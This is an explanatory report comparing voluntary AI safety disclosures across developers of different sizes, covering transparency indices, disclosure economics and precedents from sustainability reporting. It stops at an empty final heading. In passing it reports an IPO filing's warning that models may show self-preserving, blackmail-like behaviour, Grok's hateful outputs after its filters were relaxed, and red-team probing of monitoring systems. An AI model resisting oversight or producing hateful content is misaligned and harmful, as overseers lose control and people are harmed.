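# Comparing voluntary safety disclosures across AI developers of different size

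## What AI developers disclose about safety and what "size" means

Safety disclosure is the information that an AI developer publishes, or gives to an outside assessor, about its own safety testing, safeguards, incidents or governance. Regulators, customers, investors and researchers use it to judge which developers take more care, and several organisations score developers on it. Some developers have a few hundred staff, while others belong to corporate groups with more than a hundred thousand. A large company can pay a team just to write safety documents. A small one may write little down even if it tests its models carefully, so outsiders can hardly distinguish it from one that barely tests them.

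### Kinds of safety disclosure

The most familiar kind of safety disclosure is the system card (some developers say model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. In one card, OpenAI said that its "mini" and "nano" models are smaller, faster variants of its flagship. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says this detail is useful because outsiders who know that two models belong to the same family can infer what safety training they probably share.

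A system card covers one model at one date, while a safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Readers can check each later system card against the developer's framework.

Developers publish misuse and incident reports after the events they describe. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot Grok, and users soon got it to produce antisemitic language and praise for Hitler. The company removed the content, temporarily suspended Grok's text replies and acknowledged in a statement that the incident was serious, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. The AI Incident Database, an independent public repository of cases in which AI systems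 caused or nearly caused harm, listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

Some developers also answer questionnaires from outside organisations. For the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the Stanford research centre CRFM assesses how open developers are, seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The index team wrote the reports for six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The two groups do not divide neatly by size, since both include very large companies and small ones.

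Governance statements describe who controls a company and how its staff can report concerns. OpenAI, for example, has published its policy for employees who do so. Anthropic (2026) published a much longer governance statement in October 2026 in its Form S-1, the registration document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance profit against a public purpose, and an independent body elects most of its board. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), its seven co-founders will together direct a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters after the listing.

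The same filing contains safety disclosure in the narrower sense. Anthropic told investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including some that resemble blackmail, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of aligning AI with human intentions as mostly prosaic. This is a judgement about emphasis that other readers may not share. But it points to a difficulty, because the same company will stress different things when it writes for investors than when it writes for safety researchers.

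Some disclosure never reaches the public. Anthropic gave internal materials to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and answered its questions about a report on sabotage risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers attack unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues want more of this. They propose that developers report on the models they use inside their own companies under four headings:

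- capabilities, such as scores on tests of AI research skill;
- usage, such as how long a model works without human steering;
- safety mitigations, such as whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring systems;
- governance, such as which uses the company forbids and how many employees have access.

The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would see the sensitive detail. The paper concedes that regular testing may be a burden because the harder tests need a lot of computing infrastructure. It argues that the burden is modest because leading developers already run such tests at each release. That argument works for the leaders but is weaker for a company with a tenth of their engineers.

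### Practice, disclosure and outcome

People who call one developer "safer" than another may be referring to its practices, its disclosures or its outcomes. Practices are what a company does, such as running tests, closing accounts and delaying releases. Disclosures are what it says it does. Outcomes are what happens as a result, such as errors, harm and incidents.

Anthropic and xAI illustrate that a developer can disclose more about safety than another and still do worse on a particular outcome. Stanford HAI tabulated which developers report results on nine common benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) for safety and responsible behaviour. Anthropic reported three for Claude Opus 4.5, and the table shows none for xAI's Grok 4.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, put 6,000 factual questions to 26 models and measured how often they hallucinate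 (state false information with confidence). A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 22%, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. Hallucination is a narrow outcome, and its rate also varies within a company. Anthropic's small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the second-lowest rate, 26%. xAI did badly on a different outcome, hateful output in public, in the July 2025 episode.

How the developers rank on safety practice, as opposed to disclosure, is unknown. Stanford HAI points out that leading developers test and attack their own models internally but rarely report the results on a shared set of benchmarks. The blank column for Grok therefore does not mean that xAI tested nothing. xAI could run twice as many internal tests as Anthropic and still rank last on disclosure if it published none of them.

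Openness can also make a developer look worse than a silent competitor, because a company that allows no outside testing has no findings from it to explain. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure improves practice, partly because developers want to look best in class and partly because people work better when they expect an audit. Their evidence for the audit claim is a 2005 finding about employees in general, so it is reasonable to expect the same effect at AI developers, but the finding doesn't establish it. They also give legitimate reasons for withholding information, since details of a safeguard may help an attacker get around it and details of internal work may help a competitor.

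### Five measures of size

"Large" is as unclear as "safe", because a developer's size can mean its staff, its revenue, the computing power it uses for training, its number of users or the capability of its strongest model. In the 2026 figures, the same companies rank differently depending on the measure.

| Measure | Order, largest first | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic | Company headcounts, which lie outside audited accounts |
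| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI | Unaudited for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Training compute | Anthropic, Mistral | Unaudited; spending and fundraising stand in for compute |
| Users | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | Company statements, unaudited; people and firms mixed |
| Capability of the strongest model | Google, xAI and Anthropic, all ahead of OpenAI | One outside test of factual knowledge, early 2026 |

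Staff numbers bear most directly on a company's capacity to write reports. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Alphabet employs well over 100,000 people, but most of them work on search, advertising, cloud services and other products. Readers have to choose whether "Google" means the whole group or only the people who build its AI models, and the first count is many times larger than the second.

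Revenue is a less precise measure of size than it looks, because the ranking depends on the period used. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and about $10 billion for OpenAI, the latter from press reports of an investor presentation. For the whole of 2025, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic took in $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah. Scaling a 2026 disclosure by 2025 revenue would therefore rank the two companies in the wrong order.

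Annualised figures are also hard to compare, because they project a recent period's sales over a full year, and companies choose the period and decide what counts as recurring. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on unnamed sources to put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed in two months. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, from roughly the same period, is only $40 billion. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic is ahead on any of these figures, but its lead is about 60% over the $50 billion figure and only about 16% over the $70 billion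 one.

Profit would be an even worse measure of size. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of that loss came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million.

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, and some laws use it to define which developers they cover. Developers often withhold this figure, and Stanford HAI lists compute among the major gaps in what they disclose. Their spending and fundraising give a rough idea of it. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, but that total includes the cost of serving customers as well as training. The French developer Mistral raised €3 billion,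 which ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* describes as the largest equity round by a European technology company. Mistral's chief executive said the money would bring its compute to a level "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have".

OpenAI is far ahead in number of users. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, according to company data reported by Bloomberg and cited in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). Anthropic and Mistral sell largely to businesses and count firms. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, while Mistral has a little over 125 enterprise customers. One customer may deploy a model to ten employees or ten million people, so neither count shows how many people a faulty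 model could reach.

Capability is the hardest of the five to reduce to a number. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the strongest overall results across subjects on Artificial Analysis's factual test. OpenAI, which has the most users, had no model among them. The ranking could differ on a test of mathematics or programming, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

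### Size effect and size bias

A size effect is any association between a company's size and its score, whatever the cause. Size bias is the part of that effect that comes from the company's capacity to report or its visibility rather than from its safety practice.

Suppose large developers score 12 points higher than small ones on a 100-point scale. This gap is the size effect. If 7 of those points reflect tests and safeguards that small developers lack, and the other 5 reflect having staff to fill in questionnaires and write up policies, then the size bias is 5 points. A good correction removes only those 5 points, because subtracting all 12 would also erase a real difference in safety. Correcting the scores is difficult because the split cannot be worked out from the scores alone.

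Bias can also work against large companies. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, according to Stanford HAI. A failure in a chatbot with a billion users is therefore more likely to be recorded than the same failure in a niche product. If the large developers in the example have the same 7-point lead in actual safety practice, but visibility lowers their score by 9 points, they score 2 points below the small developers despite taking more care.

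Which of the five measures to use depends on why size matters. Staff or revenue suits questions about a developer's capacity to report, and number of users suits questions about its visibility. Capability indicates how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and a small company with a very capable model has no claim to leniency when that harm is the concern.

### Sustainability reporting as a precedent

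Companies of every size publish reports on their emissions, working conditions and governance, and have done so for decades. They write these reports themselves, which poses the same problem for readers as AI developers' safety disclosures. Some companies pay for assurance, an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on whether a report is free of material error, while others publish without any check. Commercial agencies rely largely on these reports to produce ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record. Researchers can therefore use data from thousands of companies to test whether size distorts the scores and what might correct the distortion.

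AI developers are a much smaller group. The 2025 transparency index covered 13, too few for many of the statistical methods that work on thousands of firms. Developers also lack an agreed unit of harm. A factory can report its emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but even counts of AI incidents differ widely. The AI Incident Database lists 362 for all of 2025, while the OECD's automated monitor of multilingual news found 435 in January 2026 alone. AI products also change too quickly for yearly reports to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 and its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November.

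## Why some developers report and others stay silent

No law obliges a developer to answer an index's questionnaire, and developers still choose much of what goes into their system cards, so anyone comparing them must interpret silence as well as statements. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mainly for companies that sell shares. Their models show when silence suggests bad news and when it may only reflect the cost of reporting.

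### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose a company knows the quality of its product, can prove it for free and cannot lie about it, and its customers know all of this. Then every company discloses its quality, except possibly the very worst.

In a simple model, many developers have safety quality ranging evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing its true figure. Customers then know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. Now the developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing, which lowers the assumed figure for the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing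 to gain by publishing.

Ronald Dye notes in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) that most theories up to then had concluded that full disclosure was best for any company able to make credible announcements. In practice companies withhold a great deal, so at least one of the conditions behind that conclusion must fail. If all the conditions held for safety disclosure, readers could treat every missing test result as a bad one, and a small developer with a good record would publish as readily as a large one.

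### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia dropped the condition that disclosure is free in a 1983 paper, which Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, sets out step by step. A manager sees a signal *y* about the true value *u* of a company and decides whether to publish it. Traders then set a price. Publishing lowers the company's value by a cost *c*, for instance because competitors learn something useful. The manager publishes only if

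E[*u* | *y*] − *c* − β(Var[*u* | *y*]) > E[*u* | *y* ≤ *x*] − β(Var[*u* | *y* ≤ *x*])

The left side is the price after disclosure, which is the value traders expect once they know the signal, minus the cost of disclosing and minus a discount β for the remaining uncertainty. The right side is the price of a company that stays silent. Traders know only that its signal is at or below some threshold *x*, so they expect a lower value and are less certain of it. Verrecchia proved that for any positive cost, exactly one threshold makes the manager's choice consistent with the traders' beliefs, and that this threshold rises with the cost. At zero cost every manager discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom had found.

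Suppose, in the example with quality from 0 to 100, that publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points and customers apply no discount for uncertainty. A developer exactly at the threshold *x* gets *x* − 10 if it publishes and *x*/2, the average of the silent group, if it does not. The two are equal at *x* = 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and customers value each of them at 10. This greatly undervalues a developer at 18, but it would get only 8 by publishing. If the cost rises to 30 points, the threshold rises to 60 and most developers stay silent. Customers can no longer tell whether a silent developer has bad results or merely results that do not justify the expense.

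*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that, when the cost of disclosure is fixed, the threshold for disclosing falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. A developer probably loses little by withholding the results of a home-made test that outsiders could not interpret, but would lose more by omitting a standard benchmark that they do understand.

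### A fixed cost and two equally safe companies

In Verrecchia's model, good and bad news cost the same to publish, but that cost can still affect large and small companies differently. For example, a hypothetical safety report might cost any developer $400,000 in staff time, legal review and outside testing, and bring benefits worth 0.02% of yearly revenue through extra sales and easier dealings with regulators. Only developers with yearly revenue above $2 billion would gain from publishing it, since 0.02% of $2 billion is $400,000.

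Suppose two developers have the same safety record, and publishing a safety report would cost each of them $400,000. Developer A has revenue of $10 billion, and the report would bring it $2 million, leaving it $1.6 million ahead. Developer B has revenue of $500 million, and the report would bring it $100,000, leaving it $300,000 worse off. A therefore publishes and B stays silent, and a reader who counts published documents will rank A higher only because it is larger.

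The result depends on the part of the cost that does not grow with the company. If larger developers also pay an extra 0.01% of revenue because they have more models to cover and more lawyers to consult, the net benefit halves and the break-even point rises to $4 billion. If the whole cost rose in proportion to revenue, there would be no break-even point, and size alone would not determine which developers report.

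The benefit of reporting can also differ between companies. Business customers may ask for documentation before they sign a contract, while few people who use a free chatbot read a system card. If reporting were worth 0.4% of revenue to a company that sells to businesses, it would break even at only $100 million in revenue. This may explain why the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, both prepared reports for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anthropic, with revenue in the billions, did not prepare one.

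### When outsiders cannot tell what a company knows

Dye changed a different condition in a 1985 paper. He kept disclosure free but assumed that some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose that half of the developers in the example have never measured their safety quality, which again ranges evenly from 0 to 100. These developers have nothing to publish, and their average quality of 50 raises what customers expect of every silent developer. A developer that has measured its quality and found it poor can stay silent too, because customers cannot tell it from one that never measured. Informed developers therefore publish nothing if their quality is below about 41. If only one developer in five lacks the information, the threshold drops to about 31.

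Size bias can arise here even if reporting costs nothing. Outsiders will usually assume that a company with thousands of engineers has run the standard tests, but a company with fifty staff may well not have. If customers expect one in five large developers and half of small ones to have no test results, a developer that knows its quality is 35 will publish if it is large and stay silent if it is small.

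Dye's assumption that ignorance is innocent only partly fits AI safety. A developer that has never checked whether its model could help someone build a weapon has worse safety practices than one that has checked, so customers should not assume that the first developer is average.

Ignorance does not explain every gap in disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists several facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but withheld a year later for newer models. For example, OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). Both companies surely know the corresponding facts about their newer models.

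### Talk and practice

The models described so far assume that a company can publish only what is true. Researchers who study corporate social responsibility (CSR), the voluntary work that companies do on social and environmental problems, drop this assumption and compare what companies publish with what they do. *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wickert, Scherer and Spence, 2016) distinguishes "talk", meaning documentation and image-building, from "walk", meaning policies and procedures that change how a company works, and examines how a company's size affects each.

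One explanation is relative cost. A report takes up a large share of a small firm's budget, but the owner can explain a new rule to 25 employees in person. A large company can easily afford the report. Its main expense is training thousands of people and making sure that every division applies the same standard. Large companies will therefore tend to report practices they haven't fully carried out, while small ones will tend to leave some of their practices unreported.

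The evidence for this comes from earlier fieldwork in Switzerland by the same three researchers and Dorothée Baumann-Pauly. *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert et al., 2013) draws on 29 interviews at five multinationals (ABB, Credit Suisse, Nestlé, Novartis and UBS) and seven small textile firms. The researchers checked the answers against company documents and outside accounts. They then rated each company's commitments, internal procedures and work with outsiders separately, on a five-stage scale from denying responsibility to leading others.

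Reporting was the only element that all five multinationals had developed strongly. Novartis had also made good progress on staff training and incentives, while the others were still at an early stage. Most of the small firms reached one of the top two stages for internal procedures but put little effort into reports. A manager at one of them, CPT, said of publishing a report, "It is expensive and it does not change anything." Another small firm, Switcher, preferred to spend its budget on regular conversations with campaign groups.

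Twelve companies are too few to establish a general rule, and these twelve differ in more than size. All the small firms came from textiles, an industry with a long history of work on labour and environmental standards, while the large ones came from banking, food, medicines and engineering. The researchers also used different indicators for each group, because small firms work informally. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but a small firm and a multinational at the same stage have not met the same criteria.

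Baumann-Pauly and colleagues also note that the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose members must report on their progress, had expelled more than 3,670 firms by July 2012 for failing to do so. Nearly 70% of those firms were small or medium-sized. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all members were that size. If the share was also about 70%, smaller firms failed to report no more often than large ones.

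Some of this should carry over to AI developers. A team of fifty can agree on a rule about model releases in one meeting, without writing a policy that an outsider could score. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and computing power whatever the size of the company, so good practice is more expensive for a small AI developer than it was for a small textile firm. A small developer that discloses nothing may have careful habits but still not have run these tests.

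### Publishing the harmless parts

A company that reports can still choose what to disclose. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators each company disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage, valued in money, that those indicators covered. The gap between the two is a measure of selective disclosure. For example, a company that reports on eight of ten indicators but omits the two that account for 70% of its damage has disclosed 80% of the indicators but only 30% of the damage, a gap of 50 points.

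The researchers found that more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. They attribute this to campaigners and journalists, who watch heavy polluters closely and are likely to notice an omission. The study did not assign scrutiny at random, so other differences between companies or countries may have contributed. It also concerned environmental damage rather than company size, but large companies usually attract more attention, which could also make them report more completely.

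AI developers disclose selectively too. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards trained into their models, but only three of those eight published evidence of how well the safeguards work. Good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may not. Researchers cannot yet apply the environmental method to these gaps because there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on the different harms from AI.

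### Pressures that come with size

Large developers have more to lose from disclosure in some respects. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people or businesses that are harmed. They also argue that copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Claimants have more reason to sue a company with more users and more money, so admitting a weakness is likely to cost a large developer more than it would cost a small competitor with the same weakness.

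The wish to protect secrets has a similar effect. Google told the index team that figures for its training compute could give competitors an idea of its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cited the protection of competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 indicators. In general, developers whose models probably took the most compute to train disclosed the least about that compute. This fits Verrecchia's model, since the leading companies have the most valuable secrets and so would lose the most by disclosing them. However, outsiders cannot check how much damage publication would do, and a company can also cite secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

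IBM, by contrast, met all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including the total cost, which it reported as about $10 million. The model is small compared with those of the leading developers, so IBM may have had less to protect.

Staff and visibility push large developers towards reporting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the companies in the index, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. On average they disclosed much less than the other eight companies about how they build their models, but slightly more about how people may use them and what happens after release. Wan and colleagues attribute the higher disclosure to the resources these companies can spend on writing policies. Size can therefore lead the same company to disclose less on one topic and more on another, a difference that a single total score doesn't show.

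Visibility also brings pressure from politicians. When Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers challenged the company over its public commitments to release them, according to Stanford (2025). But such pressure does not always work. Meta, which is at least as well known, released Llama 4 without a technical report.

### Who took part in the 2025 transparency index

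The index team contacted 23 developers. It scored the seven that submitted reports, and it used public information to score six others that it considered important. It did not score the other ten, of which Wan and colleagues name only nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

Wan and colleagues list the reasons companies gave for not reporting, but do not say which company gave which reason. One said that its team was too busy to prepare a report, which is an example of the fixed-cost problem. Another did not regard itself as an AI developer. A third considered this kind of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies in the index all do so. Cost cannot account for all the refusals, because Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia could easily have paid for a report.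 According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prepared by | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 |
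| The index team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 |

Taking part probably raises a company's score. A company can use its report to publish facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises the staff who build its models. On 59% of the indicators about building a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored a point. The scoring team also sent every company its provisional scores and invited corrections. Scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. This is better evidence than a comparison between different companies, because it tracks the same companies over a few weeks. However, a few of the changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent, not from the companies' responses.

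Companies chose whether to submit a report, so the 29-point gap between the two means does not measure this effect. A company that already discloses a lot has more to gain from submitting one. Wan and colleagues tested for this with six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model itself. The team could find these without help, so writing a report should have made no difference. Companies that wrote their own reports still met 4.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. They were therefore already more open, but six indicators are too few to show how much of the 29-point gap this explains.

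The averages also depend heavily on a few companies. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the mean score of the companies that submitted reports is 36.5, and the four that remain all scored below Anthropic's 46. Anthropic did not write its own report, but it worked extensively with the team on corrections, so the division into participants and non-participants is imprecise.

Changes in scores over time don't settle the question either. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, but Meta's fell by 29 even though it submitted a report in both years. The team also rewrote most of the indicators between the two years, and Mistral's main model was no longer one that anyone could download.

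### Who answered the 2026 safety survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also surveys developers on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. It graded nine developers in the summer of 2026 using the survey and public evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

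Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu AI, so the transparency index team had contacted all nine companies a year earlier. Two of them made different choices on the two occasions:

| Developer | Wrote a report for the 2025 transparency index | Answered the 2026 safety survey |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Z.ai | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | No | No |

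Size does not clearly separate the developers that report from those that stay silent. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, yet it took part in neither exercise. The organisation that asks may matter too. Axios notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and a company that disagrees may see little benefit in answering. Mistral said that the institute's approach penalises open models such as its own, which customers can adapt with their own safety controls.

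The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This is partly circular, because answering is one of the 37 indicators. The lowest-ranked of the five, Z.ai, scored 0.88 out of 4.3, while Alibaba, which did not answer, scored 0.87.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that there had been little interest in the survey at first and that the higher participation "shows that they care". Another possible motive follows from the unravelling argument. Silence stands out more once most competitors have answered, so a company may fill in the survey to avoid looking worse than its competitors, whatever it thinks about safety.

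## How published indices turn disclosures into scores

Index makers choose companies, write indicators, gather and score evidence, sometimes invite replies, and then combine the results. Any of these steps can favour large or small developers without anyone intending it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the transparency index) and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (the safety index) differ in how they handle these steps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the safety frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

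The December 2025 transparency index was still the latest in mid-October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The safety index has appeared four times since 2024, most recently in July 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. The twelve scores discussed here predate that update and describe the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored.

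### Choosing the companies

Wan and colleagues looked for companies with prominent models and tried to cover different regions, kinds of company and kinds of model. They left out universities, non-profits and companies that had released no model in 2025. They set no minimum for size or capability, so AI21 Labs and Writer appear in the same table as Google.

The Future of Life Institute selects companies for its safety index mainly by capability. It used the rankings of 11 April 2026 from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and also considered whether each company was still investing in the most advanced systems. It required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers in the transparency index, are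 absent from the safety index. A small developer with a modest model is unlikely to be included, regardless of its safety practices.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework and had then done so. These included small developers such as Magic and Cohere as well as Amazon and Microsoft. Six other companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had made the promise but had not published a framework, so they received no score. Cohere therefore came last, with 8%, and a reader who looks only at the ranking could conclude that it did worse than Mistral, which broke its promise and was not ranked.

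### Indicators and evidence

The transparency index has 100 yes/no indicators: 34 on how a company builds its model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. One covers who provides the computing power, and another covers whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Each comes with notes on what counts and an example of a good answer. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter for 2025. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in vague terms, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new, so the average score fell from 58 to about 41 partly because the indicators are harder to meet.

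The safety index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Some indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, depend heavily on what the company says about itself. But four of the nine indicators on current harms are results from safety benchmarks, which outside groups can run on any model they can use.

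SaferAI's 65 criteria adapt standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

The three teams also looked for evidence in different places. For the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports had four weeks, with up to two more on request, whatever their size. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and also ran an AI agent over the same material. People checked everything the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, and on 8 the team found information that the agent had missed. A search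 by people alone would have overlooked a good deal of what these six companies had published and put them at a further disadvantage.

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, journalism, outside research and a 35-question survey. It also explained Chinese regulation to its reviewers, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the Western expectation that firms publish safety documents voluntarily. The institute describes no similar guidance on what to expect from small companies.

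Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, more than 100 pages in total, whereas SaferAI's 2024 ratings had drawn on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. Stelling's team narrowed the evidence partly because some companies publish much more than others, which "could bias assessment toward larger Providers". Theirs is the only one of the three methods with a rule designed to limit an advantage of size. Under this rule, a company can't gain points simply by publishing more documents, although a large legal and policy team can still write a more detailed framework than a small one.

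### Scoring and replies

Two members of the transparency index team independently scored each of the 13 companies on each of the 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. The average score before companies replied was about 31, and two people who each awarded points at random on 31% of the indicators would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is roughly (0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) = 0.75. Researchers usually consider this substantial agreement.

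Companies' replies probably affected the final ranking more than the scorers' disagreements did. Companies had one week for a first response, and many then exchanged emails or held meetings with the team. On average, they clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. That gain is larger than the gap between most neighbours in the middle of the table, where six companies scored between 31 and 46 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points and finished 20 points above Anthropic; without that gain, it would have finished one point above. Small companies can benefit from replying, but only if someone has time to do it.

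The safety index relies on the judgement of seven reviewers from AI research, policy and advocacy. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving one letter per domain and deciding how much weight each indicator deserved. The Future of Life Institute turned the letters into numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. The grading scales set an absolute standard "regardless of company size or geography". Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Companies can supply information through the survey, but the institute's description of its method does not include a chance to challenge provisional grades.

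Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. They did not independently score everything twice, so they cannot report an agreement rate, but they published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers can check individual decisions. They rescored companies that updated their frameworks during the work but do not describe a formal process for companies to reply. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that finished third.

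### What a missing disclosure costs

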